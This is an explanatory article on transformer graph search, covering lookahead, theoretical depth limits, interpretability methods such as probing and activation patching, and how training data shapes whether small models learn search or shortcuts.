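# How search and reasoning scale in transformers, and the circuits that carry out search

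## What does it mean for a transformer to search?

A transformer is a neural network that reads a sequence of tokens (words, pieces of words or other symbols) and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Nearly all large language models are transformers. Search means finding a sequence of steps from a start to a goal when some steps lead to dead ends. Examples include planning a route through one-way streets, looking for a proof, and looking for a winning line in chess. Search is difficult because a wrong first step can look just as good as the right one until several steps later.

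It is hard to tell from ordinary text whether transformers can search, and whether larger ones search better, because nobody can be sure which problems were in a language model's training data or which hints in the wording give the answer away. Researchers have therefore worked mostly with small transformers that they train from scratch on graphs, where a program can generate unlimited new problems and check every answer. These experiments give unusually exact results, but only about small models on artificial problems. How much of this holds for large language models is a separate question.

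### The graph-search task

A directed graph is a set of points (vertices) connected by one-way links (edges). In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer to read a list of edges in random order, a start vertex and a goal vertex, then output a single token for the next vertex on a path from the start to the goal. Their graphs contained no cycles, and the goal was always reachable. They shuffled the vertex numbers so they carried no information about the graph's shape. If several paths reached the goal, they accepted the next vertex on any of them.

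The same task is also proof search in a very simple logic. Their example concerns Alice, and it has five rules of the form "if Alice is this, then Alice is that":

- mammal → warm-blooded
- warm-blooded → can shiver
- mammal → has fur
- has fur → sheds
- bird → warm-blooded

Given that Alice is a mammal, the model must prove that she can shiver. Each statement is a vertex and each rule is an edge, so a proof is a path from "mammal" to "can shiver". Two rules apply at the start. One gives "warm-blooded", the correct next step, and the other gives "has fur", which is an equally valid deduction but leads only to "sheds". Almost any richer logic includes rules of this kind, so Saparov and colleagues treat the task as a minimum requirement for proving harder things in general. They also trained small transformers on the problems written as sentences, and training progressed much as it did with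 bare vertex numbers.

Other researchers ask for different outputs. Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, asked for the whole path from the root of a 16-vertex tree to a chosen leaf. Ma and Sojoudi (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, let the model write down every vertex it visits, including dead ends.

### Lookahead

Two graphs of the same size can differ greatly in difficulty. If the goal is a neighbour of the start, the model has only to find one edge. Saparov and colleagues measure difficulty by lookahead, the number of steps a model must examine from the start before it can tell the right first step from the wrong ones:

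L = min( |P|, max |Sᵢ| )

Here P is the path from the start to the goal, the Sᵢ are the other paths that leave the start and share no other vertex with P, and the bars denote the number of edges.

Suppose a graph has two branches, S → A → B → C → D → G and S → X → Y → Z, where S is the start and G is the goal. The path to the goal has length 5 and the other branch has length 3, so L = min(5, 3) = 3. A model can identify the right branch by following the A branch for five steps to G, or by following the X branch for three steps, reaching the end without meeting G, and concluding that the goal must be on the other branch. L is the smaller of these two step counts. Elimination works only once every wrong branch is exhausted, so the formula takes the maximum of their lengths. Adding another dead end of length 7 would raise L to min(5, 7) = 5. In the Alice example, both branches have length 2,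 so L = 2.

Lookahead describes the problem, not how a model solves it. For example, an algorithm that follows edges backwards from G would pass through D, C and B to reach A without ever visiting the dead end. L also doesn't depend on the number of branches, so a graph with ten dead ends of length 3 has the same lookahead as a graph with one.

The two textbook search algorithms, breadth-first and depth-first search, visit vertices in different orders. Breadth-first search visits every vertex one step from the start, then every vertex two steps away, and so on until it reaches the goal. It finds a shortest path, and it can process all the vertices at the same distance in parallel. Depth-first search follows one branch as far as it goes, marking each vertex it passes, and at a dead end it backs up to the last vertex with an unvisited child. It handles one vertex at a time, so a model can write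 out the search token by token.

### The parts of a transformer that matter here

A transformer first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. It then passes all the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update for every position in the sequence and adds it to the vector already there:

xᵢ(ℓ) = xᵢ(ℓ−1) + aᵢ(ℓ) + mᵢ(ℓ)

In this notation, which follows Brinkmann and colleagues, xᵢ(ℓ) is the vector at position i after layer ℓ, aᵢ is the output of the layer's attention part, and mᵢ is the output of the MLP, a small network that works on each position separately. Layers only add to the vector at each position, so it is a running total of everything that earlier layers wrote there. Interpretability researchers call this total the residual stream. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a shared channel through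 which the components exchange information. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into one score per possible token, called a logit, and a further formula turns the logits into probabilities.

Attention is the only part of a transformer that moves information between positions. Each position produces a query, a key and a value vector. The better a query matches a key, the more of the corresponding value the attention head adds to the querying position. When one key gets nearly all the weight, the head in effect copies information from one position to another. In a graph problem, the vector for "warm-blooded" in one rule can therefore receive information from "warm-blooded" in another, so two edges can join into a longer path.

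A transformer's depth, or number of layers, limits how many rounds of copying can build on one another. Its width, the number of entries in the vector at each position, limits how much a single position can hold, such as a set of reachable vertices. A standard transformer has roughly 12 × depth × width² parameters outside its embeddings, so for a fixed parameter count, a deeper model must be narrower. The model of Brinkmann and colleagues has 6 layers and a width of 128, which gives about 1.2 million of these parameters.

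Most language models also use a causal mask, which stops a position from attending to later positions. If a prompt lists an edge as A followed by B, the position of B can receive information from A, but not the reverse. Saparov and colleagues removed the mask in their main models because their prompts list edges in random order, so a position may need information from a later one. They repeated the scaling experiments with masked models closer to current language models, and these had the same trouble with larger graphs.

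### Searching in one pass and searching in writing

A forward pass is one run of the input through all the layers, and it produces one output token. In single-pass search, the model has to compare all the branches within that run, using a fixed number of layers. Alternatively, the model can write intermediate tokens before it answers, which is called chain of thought. Each token is added to the input, where later forward passes can read it. The tokens therefore serve as external memory, and the model gets one forward pass for each token it writes.

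How much search a model must do in a single pass depends on what its tokens record. The model of Brinkmann and colleagues writes a path of several vertices, but the path records only the answer, so at every fork the model has to choose the right child in one pass. Saparov and colleagues make the same point about chain of thought in language models. If the chain contains only correct steps, the model still has to do a full search before each step in the worst case. Saparov and He had already observed in 2022 that language models produced errors after a wrong turn. A depth-first trace includes wrong turns, so at each step the model only has to find an unvisited child of the current vertex, or back up if there is none.

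### Scaling laws, and three questions about size

A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts a model's performance from its size, its training data or the computation spent on it. The best-known ones concern loss, which is the average of −log p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers of up to 1.5 billion parameters on web text and found that, with ample data,

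Loss(N) = (N_c / N)^α_N

N is the number of parameters outside the embeddings. The exponent α_N, about 0.076, sets how quickly the loss falls as N grows. The constant N_c, about 8.8 × 10¹³, depends on the vocabulary, so it has no deeper meaning. Doubling N multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, or about 0.95. Halving the loss would take a model roughly nine thousand times larger.

A common variant adds a floor that the loss cannot go below. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) writes it as Loss(C) = Loss_∞ + A·C^−α, where Loss_∞ is the floor, C can stand for parameters, data or computation, and A is a fitted constant. With the floor subtracted and both axes on logarithmic scales, the curve becomes a straight line with slope −α. For text, *Scaling Laws for Linear Complexity Language Models* (2024) gives the usual interpretation of the floor as the unpredictability of language itself, which no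 model can remove.

A smooth curve of this kind is weak evidence about search because loss is averaged over all tokens, and few tokens in web text depend on comparing branches several steps ahead. Kaplan and colleagues found that a model with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers. If search depends on successive rounds of copying, those two models could differ greatly in their ability to search despite having similar average loss. Training on graph data does not by itself make the curve stronger evidence. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) reports clean power laws for two-layer transformers that predict random walks on a graph of about 8,000 vertices, but a random walk has no goal, so predicting it requires no search.

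"Can transformers search?" is several questions, and much disagreement comes from confusing them. One is whether the architecture can express a search algorithm, meaning that some setting of the weights makes the network carry it out. Mathematicians answer this by constructing such weights or by proving that none exist at a given size. Another is whether training finds such weights. Training usually means gradient descent, which starts from random weights and repeatedly adjusts them slightly to lower the loss, and it can settle on weights that do something else. *Provable Failure of Language Models in Learning Majority Boolean Logic* (2025) studies this gap between what transformers can express and what they learn on a much simpler problem, deciding whether most of a list of bits are ones. Transformers can represent that function, but the paper argues that gradient descent may still fail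 to find it.

For graph problems too, a proof that a transformer can express a solution does not show that it can learn one. Saparov and colleagues cite a proof by Merrill and Sabharwal that a transformer with chain of thought can simulate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, but point out that the proof does not establish whether a transformer can be trained to do a particular task. Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, focuses on whether transformers can learn the solution for one family of star-shaped graphs, having shown in earlier work that they can express it. Ma and Sojoudi prove both kinds of result separately. They construct a two-layer transformer that carries out depth-first search, then show that an idealised form of gradient descent can learn the behaviour from suitably chosen examples. Such pairs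 of proofs are still rare, and *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), an overview of the theory, describes connecting formal results to real trained models as a central challenge.

Whether performance improves with size is a separate question from the other two. Extra layers may let a model express deeper searches, while extra width may make the same algorithm easier to learn or may add nothing the graph requires. So if a model fails at a lookahead of 12, we cannot tell from that alone whether to add layers or change the training data.

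### Looking inside a trained model

A model that answers correctly may be searching, or it may be using a shortcut, a rule that happens to give the right answer on most training examples. To tell which, researchers look for the circuit behind the answer. Barez and colleagues define a circuit as a part of the network's computational graph that contributes to a particular behaviour. Its nodes are components such as attention heads, and its edges are the paths information takes between them.

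One tool is the probe, a small classifier trained to read information from the network's activations, the numbers it computes on a given input. Brinkmann and colleagues trained a probe on 8,000 examples to recover a whole edge A → B from the vector at a single position. After the first layer, its F1 score (where 1 is perfect) was 1.00 at the position of B and 0.19 at the position of A. The scores differ because the causal mask blocks information from later positions, so the position of A cannot receive information about B.

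A successful probe shows that information is present, but not that the model uses it, a distinction that *What do your logits know?* (2026) calls well established. The probe may also be detecting something correlated with its target. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) gives the example of a probe that identifies a word's grammatical category with 85% accuracy but may only be recognising the word. On graphs, a probe for "this vertex is reachable from the start" could do well by detecting how many edges the vertex has. A more powerful probe is also more likely to work out an answer that the network never computed, a concern that Belinkov (2021) discusses in *Probing Classifiers*.

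Finding out what a model uses requires interfering with it. In ablation, the experimenter overwrites a component's activation with zeros, or with its average over many inputs, and sees whether the behaviour breaks. This test is imprecise because it removes everything the component was carrying. Some researchers also object that it pushes the network into states that no real input would produce, as Conmy and colleagues (2023) note in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*.

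Activation patching replaces an activation with one from another input. For the graph above, two prompts could differ only in the goal, G in one and Z in the other, so that the correct first step is A for G and X for Z. The experimenter runs the model on the prompt with goal G and saves its activations, then runs it on the prompt with goal Z, overwrites one activation with the saved one, and checks how far the logits move from X towards A. Repeating this across layers and positions shows where information about the goal affects the choice. Patching traces only what differs between the two inputs, so it misses components that handle the edge list in the same way for both prompts, however important they are.

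Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that the direction of the swap also matters. Copying an activation from the correct run into a corrupted one tests whether it is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying from the corrupted run into the correct one tests whether it is necessary. If the behaviour needs two components together, only the necessity test finds both, because restoring one alone has no effect. That test can miss them if either component is enough, since the other still works when one is broken, and then only the sufficiency test finds both. Real networks have this kind of redundancy in backup heads, which take over when another head fails. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which the backup made up about 70% of the lost effect, so removing the main head would show less than a third of its contribution.

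## How far can a transformer search in one pass?

Each layer allows one round of copying between positions, so the number of layers limits how far a search can reach in one forward pass. Suppose the input has one position for each vertex, and each position starts with a list of that vertex's neighbours. To find that the goal G is eight edges from the start S, the model has to join eight edges into a path by its last layer.

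In the slowest scheme, every vertex collects its neighbours' lists at each layer, so its reach grows by one edge per layer. Graph neural networks that pass messages only along a graph's own edges work this way. Attention can link any two positions, even if no edge joins their vertices, so faster schemes are possible. Once the position for a vertex lists every vertex up to four edges away, it can attend to the positions of the farthest ones and copy their lists, which extend four edges further. Reach then doubles at each layer. *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes a scheme that triples it. Starting from a reach of one edge, six layers extend it to 7 edges in the slowest scheme, 64 with doubling and 729 with tripling.

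### Why the depth needed grows with the logarithm of the distance

If reach doubles at each layer, ten layers cover 1,024 edges and eleven cover 2,048, so the number of layers needed grows with the logarithm of the distance. *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2024) proves that logarithmic depth is enough for one basic graph problem, and that much shallower transformers can't solve it if a widely used conjecture holds.

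A transformer can find the connected components of a graph, the groups of vertices that paths join together, with depth proportional to log D. Here D is the largest diameter of any component, meaning the greatest shortest-path distance between two of its vertices. This result comes from comparing transformers with a standard model of a computing cluster, in which each machine has a memory much smaller than the whole input. The machines work in rounds, computing on what they hold and then exchanging messages. One attention layer can carry out one exchange, so a transformer with R + 1 layers can reproduce an algorithm that takes R rounds. A known cluster algorithm finds connected components in a number of rounds proportional to log D.

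Conversely, a cluster can simulate a transformer in a number of rounds proportional to the transformer's depth, so a very shallow transformer for connectivity would give a very fast cluster algorithm. The one-versus-two-cycle conjecture implies that no such algorithm exists. It states that any cluster algorithm needs a number of rounds at least proportional to log N to tell a single ring of N vertices from two separate rings of N/2. The two graphs look the same locally because every vertex in both has exactly two neighbours. Nobody has proved the conjecture, but if it is true, the depth a transformer needs for connectivity must grow at least in proportion to log D.

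This lower bound also requires the model's total width across all attention heads to be well below D. Sanford and colleagues let the MLP at each position compute any function, so a position wide enough to hold the whole graph could solve the problem without further layers. *Understanding Transformer Reasoning Capabilities via Graph Algorithms* (2024) extends the result to a wider class of parallelisable graph tasks under the same conjecture. To solve them with less than logarithmic depth, a transformer would need width proportional to the input length, or more than polynomially many pause tokens, which are blank tokens that provide extra working space.

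*A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) relies on another unproven assumption, the standard conjecture that the class TC⁰ does not contain all of the class NL. TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of constant depth and polynomial size can solve when their gates can count how many inputs are on. A transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in TC⁰, even if its width grows polynomially with the input length. Deciding whether a directed graph has a path from one vertex to another is complete for NL, meaning that every other problem in NL can be translated into it. If a fixed-depth transformer could solve this problem for graphs of every size, all of NL would lie inside TC⁰, contradicting the conjecture.

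Merrill and Sabharwal's argument applies to much wider models than the cycle conjecture does, but it rules out only depth that stays constant as graphs grow. The cycle conjecture also rules out depth that grows more slowly than the logarithm of graph size. Both concern graphs of unlimited size, so a particular model could still solve every graph up to some size.

### What a fixed number of layers can do

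Merrill and Sabharwal calculated such a limit by constructing weights for directed connectivity. Their model keeps a table B whose entry for vertices i and j records whether a path of limited length leads from i to j. It repeatedly applies these rules:

B₀(i, j) is true if i = j or an edge leads from i to j

C_{ℓ+1}(i, k, j) is true if B_ℓ(i, k) and B_ℓ(k, j) are both true

B_{ℓ+1}(i, j) is true if C_{ℓ+1}(i, k, j) is true for some k

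B_ℓ covers paths of up to 2^ℓ edges. Each round doubles the maximum length by using C to find a midpoint k where two shorter paths join. A round takes two layers, one for C and one for B. The model also needs 17 layers at the start, mostly to work out which vertices each position represents, and one at the end to read off the answer. The total for n vertices is 18 + 2⌈log₂ n⌉ layers, where the brackets mean rounding up, so 32 layers are enough for 128 vertices and 80 for about 2.1 billion.

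Those figures cover only depth. The construction also needs n³ padding tokens, one for every combination of i, k and j. For 128 vertices that is about 2.1 million tokens, and for 2.1 billion vertices it is about 10²⁸, far more than any computer could process. The 80-layer figure shows how little depth the problem requires, but we can't infer from it what an actual 80-layer language model can do.

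Both groups also trained models, though on tasks without branches. Sanford and colleagues used a task called k-hop induction. Each hop finds the most recent earlier occurrence of the current token and moves to the token just after it, and the model must make k hops in a row. They proved that ⌊log₂ k⌋ + 2 layers suffice (the brackets mean rounding down), even with a causal mask and constant width. They then trained models of 500,000 to 5 million parameters on sequences of 100 tokens, with k from 0 to 16. Four-layer models did well up to k = 4, five-layer models up to 8 and six-layer models up to 16. The attention patterns resembled the intermediate steps of the solution constructed in the proof.

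Merrill and Sabharwal trained models to track the combined effect of a series of permutations of five objects. Each doubling of the length a model could handle required about 4.8 more layers. On their fitted curves, increasing depth from 6 to 24 layers raises that length from about 23 to about 310, while making a 6-layer model eight times wider raises it only from about 9 to about 30. Gradient descent can therefore find solutions that use depth efficiently. But each problem in these two experiments had only one chain to follow, so the models never had to choose between branches.

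### The exact limit of 3^L

Results about logarithmic growth do not specify the constants, so they cannot predict the distance at which a given model will fail. Ye and colleagues found an exact limit for a simplified architecture called the disentangled transformer, which has attention layers but no MLPs. Each layer appends its output to the vector at each position instead of adding it to that vector, which makes the flow of information easier to trace.

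The task is connectivity in an undirected graph, where edges run both ways. The input is the adjacency matrix A, a grid with a 1 in row i and column j if an edge joins vertices i and j, and 0 otherwise. Ye and colleagues also put 1s on the diagonal, as if every vertex had an edge to itself. Multiplying m copies of A together gives Aᵐ, whose entry in row i and column j is the number of m-step walks from i to j. The diagonal 1s let a walk stay at a vertex for a step, so this entry is positive exactly when i and j are at most m edges apart. A high enough power of A therefore shows which vertices are connected by a path.

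Each attention layer computes

Attn(h) = (1/n) · ReLU(h W hᵀ) · h

where h holds one row for each vertex, hᵀ is h with its rows and columns swapped, W is the layer's weight matrix, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. If W is the identity matrix, every number involved is zero or positive, and the layer in effect computes h·hᵀ·h. When h contains Aᵐ, the result contains Aᵐ·Aᵐ·Aᵐ = A³ᵐ, because an undirected graph's matrix is unchanged by swapping rows and columns. The first layer therefore produces A³, the second A⁹ and the third A²⁷. With L layers, the model gives the right answer for every pair of vertices in every graph of diameter up to 3^L.

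The factor 3 arises because the query, the key and the value each contribute one stretch of path. In a row of ten vertices numbered 0 to 9, vertex 0's list initially covers 0 and 1, and vertex 2's list covers 1, 2 and 3. These lists overlap at 1, so vertex 0 attends to vertex 2 and copies its list, which extends vertex 0's reach to 3. At the next layer, the lists of vertices 0 and 6 overlap at 3, so vertex 0 copies vertex 6's list, which extends to 9.

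Ye and colleagues also proved that no choice of nonnegative weights does better. For any such weights, an L-layer model makes a mistake on some graph of diameter 3^L + 1, provided the graph has at least (7/3)·3^L + 2 vertices. For two layers, the diameter is 10 and the minimum is 23 vertices.

The proof covers only models without negative weights and considers two cases. In the first case, some layer gives a positive score to two vertices that no path connects. Later layers cannot cancel this error because they have no negative weights. Ye and colleagues keep the few edges that cause the error and arrange other vertices into a chain of 3^L + 1 edges, which gives the graph the required diameter without correcting the error. In the second case, the weights never produce such an error. Information then cannot travel more than 3^L edges in L layers, so the model misses the connection between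 two vertices 3^L + 1 edges apart.

To see whether trained models have the same limit, Ye and colleagues trained a two-layer disentangled transformer on random graphs of 24 vertices and a three-layer one on random graphs of 64, without forcing the weights to be nonnegative. The two-layer model was at least 99% accurate for vertices up to 9 edges apart and unreliable beyond that. A standard two-layer transformer also had a limit of 9, and the three-layer disentangled model had a limit of 27. These results are good evidence that the theorem describes a real limit on small networks, although they cover only two depths.

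However, checking whether two nodes are connected is easier than choosing a step. In an undirected graph, if S is connected to the goal G, then so is every neighbour of S, through S if necessary. A model therefore can't choose a step by checking which neighbours are connected to the goal.

### Choosing a step in a directed graph

Ma and Sojoudi extend their two-layer depth-first search with layers that look ahead before choosing each move. With k ≥ 3 layers, the model checks which unvisited children of the current vertex can reach the goal within 2^(k−3) edges. If any can, it moves to the first of them in a fixed order. Otherwise it continues the ordinary depth-first search. Counting the edge to the child, the model looks ahead 1 + 2^(k−3) edges, which is 2, 3, 5 and 9 edges for three, four, five and six layers.

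The prompt lists each edge as a source token followed by a target token. The first layer copies the source to the target's position, so one position holds the whole edge u → v, and it also copies the goal there. The second layer gathers the vertices one edge away from u into a source list and those one edge away from v into a target list. Each of the next k − 3 layers doubles the reach of both lists by looking up the edges that start at each vertex on a list and adding the contents of those edges' source lists. The last layer checks whether the goal is on each child's list and whether the search has already visited that child.

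In the earlier example, the path S → A → B → C → D → G reaches the goal, while S → X → Y → Z is a dead end. The goal is five edges from S, so Ma and Sojoudi's construction needs five layers to detect that A leads to G. The graph's lookahead is only 3, but the construction doesn't check for dead ends, so it can't choose A by ruling out X. With four layers, it can't detect a path to the goal through either A or X, so it picks whichever comes first in its fixed order.

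The test also does not show which child is closer to the goal. If S has edges to both X and G, and X has an edge to G, both children pass with a horizon of 2. The model may then go through X even though the goal is one step away.

The table compares this horizon with the three growth rates, each of which starts from a reach of one edge.

| Layers | One edge per layer | Doubling | Tripling (Ye and colleagues) | Horizon (Ma and Sojoudi) |
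|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | – |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 9 | – |
| 3 | 4 | 8 | 27 | 2 |
| 4 | 5 | 16 | 81 | 3 |
| 5 | 6 | 32 | 243 | 5 |
| 6 | 7 | 64 | 729 | 9 |
| 10 | 11 | 1,024 | 59,049 | 129 |

Much of the gap between the last two columns comes from the form of the input and output. Ye and colleagues supply the adjacency matrix, so every position holds its vertex's neighbours before the first layer, and the model's scores are the answer. In Ma and Sojoudi's work, two layers assemble the same information from a list of tokens, and another layer turns it into a move.

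The growth rates differ because the two models match positions differently. In Ye and colleagues' scheme, a vertex attends to another when their lists overlap, so the path between them can be twice as long as either list's reach. In a directed graph, overlapping lists don't guarantee a path, because two vertices may both lead to a third without either leading to the other. Ma and Sojoudi's model matches a list against the single vertex where an edge starts, so it joins only two stretches of path at a time.

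They also do not prove that their horizon is the best possible for k layers, whereas Ye and colleagues' limit is exact. A better construction for directed graphs might reach further.

### What the theorems leave out

Most of these constructions need storage that grows with the graph. After L layers, each vector in the disentangled transformer has 2^(L+1) × n entries for a graph of n vertices. The width of Ma and Sojoudi's model is proportional to the number of vertices, and they argue that exact depth-first search cannot be done with much less, because a graph of n vertices has 2^n possible sets of visited vertices and the model has to distinguish them all. A model of width 128, such as the one Brinkmann and colleagues trained, cannot give each vertex its own entry in a graph of more than 128 vertices, however many layers it has. Merrill and Sabharwal put the storage in padding tokens instead.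 Sanford and colleagues' general construction for connectivity needs less width, but it allows the computation at each position to be arbitrarily complicated.

Numerical precision can also limit the search. Ma and Sojoudi's lists hold counts that can grow very large as the layers combine them, and their construction allows each number a number of bits proportional to 2^(k−3). Adding a layer doubles the look-ahead radius, but it also roughly doubles the bits per number. Their look-ahead model also has no causal mask, unlike most language models.

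Above all, training may not find the constructed weights. Ma and Sojoudi's training result covers only the two-layer model with its first layer fixed in advance, not the deeper models that look ahead. Ye and colleagues trained a standard two-layer transformer on random graphs of 20 vertices, and it solved nearly all new graphs of the same kind. But it failed on almost every graph made of two separate ten-vertex chains, even though connected vertices in those graphs are at most 9 edges apart, a distance two layers can cover.

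## When does training produce search and when a shortcut?

A model can have enough layers for a search and still not learn it. Gradient descent favours whatever lowers the loss on the training examples, and a shortcut often does that sooner than a search algorithm. Small changes to the examples can determine whether the model guesses or searches almost perfectly.

### The path-star failure

*The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) introduces a task that looks trivial but that standard training fails to teach. The task uses a path-star graph, in which several separate chains, or arms, of equal length lead away from a central start vertex. The goal is the last vertex of one arm. The model reads the edges in random order, followed by the start and the goal, and must write out the path between them. Its only choice is which arm to take from the start, because the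 arms don't branch.

Suppose the arms are S → A → B → G and S → X → Y → Z, and the goal is G. One easy solution is to work backwards from G. Only one edge ends at G, and it comes from B. Only one edge ends at B, and it comes from A, which is next to S. The model can then write the path as S → A → B → G.

Language models normally learn by teacher forcing, which means that at each position in the answer the model receives the correct earlier tokens and learns to predict the next one. For this graph the loss is

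−log p(A | graph, S) − log p(B | graph, S, A) − log p(G | graph, S, A, B)

where "graph" stands for the whole prompt, including the goal. To predict B, the model only has to find the edge that begins with A, which is already in its input, and copy the other end. It can get from B to G in the same way. This copying ignores the goal and takes very little machinery, so training finds it quickly. The last two terms then fall to almost zero and have little further effect on the weights.

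Only the loss term for A remains. Copying doesn't help there, because edges lead from S to both A and X. The model has to trace the arm back from G, and a partly correct trace is no better than a guess. Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that this makes the backward search very hard to discover. If the model could perform any of c operations at each of l steps, there are cˡ combinations (100,000 for ten operations and five steps), and only the right one lowers the loss. The later vertices of the path could have taught the model the individual steps, but once it predicts them by copying, they no longer provide that signal. Bachmann and Nagarajan call the copying rule the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its trainer's involuntary cues.

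Bachmann and Nagarajan trained a small transformer from scratch, a pretrained GPT-2 Large, and Mamba, which does not use attention. Each model saw 200,000 graphs, and the test graphs had the same shape as the training graphs. The models fitted their training data perfectly, but on new graphs with d arms they found the right path only about 1/d of the time, the rate for guessing. To check for copying, Bachmann and Nagarajan gave the models a random neighbour of the start as the first step. In nearly every setting, the models followed that arm to its end almost 100% of the time, whether or not it led to the goal.

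Two changes to training helped. When the models had to write the path from goal to start, every step became a simple lookup and they learned the task. The other change, "teacherless" training, replaces the correct earlier tokens with identical blanks so that the model can't copy them. Most models then couldn't fit even the training data, but some solved the easier graphs. In a successful run with GPT-2 Large, accuracy rose first for vertices near the goal and later for those near the start, as expected if the model had learned to work backwards. Bachmann and Nagarajan therefore blame the training objective and not the transformer architecture.

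### Changes that make the task learnable

Frydenlund (2024), in *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models*, removed the opportunity to copy by asking for only the first vertex after the start. The models still failed in all 44 runs, so copying does not directly prevent a model from learning the first step. This result is compatible with Bachmann and Nagarajan's argument that copying wastes the training signal from the later vertices, since this version of the task never provides that signal. But it does not explain why the models failed to learn the first step when given the goal and trained on the correct first vertex.

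Part of the difficulty comes from the data. Two arms of five vertices each, counting the shared start, and 100 possible labels allow about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ different problems. A training set of two million examples will almost never contain the same graph with two different goals, so a model can fit it using accidental associations between labels. Frydenlund added copies of each graph with a different goal. With this change and more layers, a transformer without a causal mask learned the task in 91% to 100% of runs, depending on the number of arms, while models with a causal mask never did.

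That comparison doesn't show that the mask was responsible, because the unmasked model also trained on answers with randomly hidden tokens, which limits copying. An encoder-decoder model is a cleaner test of teacher forcing. It reads the graph without a mask but writes the answer one token at a time, with the correct earlier tokens as input. It succeeded in a few runs, so teacher forcing makes the task hard to learn but not impossible.

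In *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, Frydenlund returned to causally masked models, this time with 8 layers, a width of 64 and a constant supply of new graphs, 100 million in all. The standard task still defeated them, even with two arms and nine vertices. Yet they could learn small path-star graphs after any one of these changes:

- hiding or replacing some of the correct earlier tokens during training
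- training the model at each step to rank all the remaining vertices on the path, nearest first
- training on certain branching trees and testing on path-star graphs
- choosing the training goal from anywhere along an arm instead of always from its end
- mixing arms of different lengths

Frydenlund argues that each change gives the model easier versions of the same search. If the goal can be anywhere on the arm, it is sometimes next to the start, and a single lookup solves the problem. A goal two steps away needs one more lookup, so the model can learn the backward search one step at a time. Hiding tokens has a similar effect. If A is hidden when the model predicts B, the model has to trace back from G to B, which is most of the trace it needs to predict A.

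Training with different goals or mixed lengths leaves copying fully available, so a model can learn to search without the shortcut being removed. This is the strongest evidence against blaming next-token prediction in general, because only the examples changed and the objective stayed the same.

The order of the edges also matters. When Frydenlund listed each arm's edges in order but still mixed edges from different arms, masked models learned many of the small graphs without any other help. The mask lets information move only forwards, so a model that reads shuffled edges needs separate rules for joining an edge to a later one and to an earlier one.

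Frydenlund argues that the main difficulty of the task is reconstructing an arm from shuffled edges, not planning. In one attempted remedy, the model had to list the first and last vertices of every arm in pairs before answering. It learned which vertices came first and which came last, but it learned to pair them and solve the task in only 4 of 80 runs. This failure supports the argument because pairing the vertices only requires following edges, without choosing between arms.

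These remedies all became less reliable as the arms grew longer or more numerous, and Frydenlund ran only five trials per setting. Varying the goal's position worked in only 3 of 20 runs under conditions closer to the original experiment, with a fixed dataset, 100 labels and the question placed after the graph.

In an undated *FAQ* about the original paper, Nagarajan accepts that the striking failure requires arms that don't branch, which is unlike natural language, and says he would expect a model trained on mixed lengths to solve the task. He maintains that next-token training may waste data and computation even when the model eventually recovers from the shortcut. Frydenlund's experiments do not refute this narrower claim.

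### Random, star and balanced graphs

Saparov and colleagues varied the training graphs while keeping the model and the objective the same. Their models had 6 layers and a width of 16, and each trained on 883 million examples of up to 41 vertices. The answer was a single vertex, so the models had no path to copy.

The "naive" training set consisted of random graphs. The generator put the vertices in a line and gave each one between one and four incoming edges from randomly chosen earlier vertices. It then picked a start and a goal at random, keeping only pairs connected by a path.

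Such random graphs rarely need much lookahead. For a lookahead of 5, the goal must be at least five edges from the start, and another path of at least five edges must leave the start without meeting the path to the goal. Random edges tend to create short routes and join branches together. Each additional step of lookahead requires both paths to be longer, and the probability of generating such a graph falls exponentially. Most of the graphs had a lookahead of 1 or 2, and values above 6 were extremely unlikely.

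The star training set contained path-star graphs with varying numbers and lengths of arms. For the balanced distribution, Saparov and colleagues first sampled the lookahead L uniformly from 1 to 20. The generator then built a path of L edges from start to goal and added one or more branches of about the same length. L is at most 20 because two branches of 20 edges and their shared start use all 41 vertices.

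At that stage a model could still exploit the graph's structure, because the start would be the only vertex with no incoming edge and every other vertex would have exactly one. The generator therefore adds a chain leading into the start, then extra vertices with several incoming and outgoing edges. Some vertices end up with many edges, so a model can't assume that every vertex has few.

The table gives each model's accuracy on new graphs, with ranges where a row covers several lookaheads. The last column is for a model trained on balanced graphs with lookahead up to 12.

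| Test graphs | Trained on naive | Trained on star | Trained on balanced | Trained on balanced, L ≤ 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 0.99 | 0.65 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Star | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Balanced, L = 1–4 | 0.93–1.00 | 0.98–1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| L = 5–8 | 0.26–0.33 | 0.98–1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| L = 9–12 | 0.33–0.43 | 0.96–1.00 | 0.96–1.00 | 1.00 |
| L = 13 | 0.43 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
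| L = 14 | 0.51 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| L = 15 | 0.52 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.84 |
| L = 16 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.67 |
| L = 17–20 | 0.49–0.52 | 0.92–1.00 | 0.97–0.98 | 0.49–0.53 |

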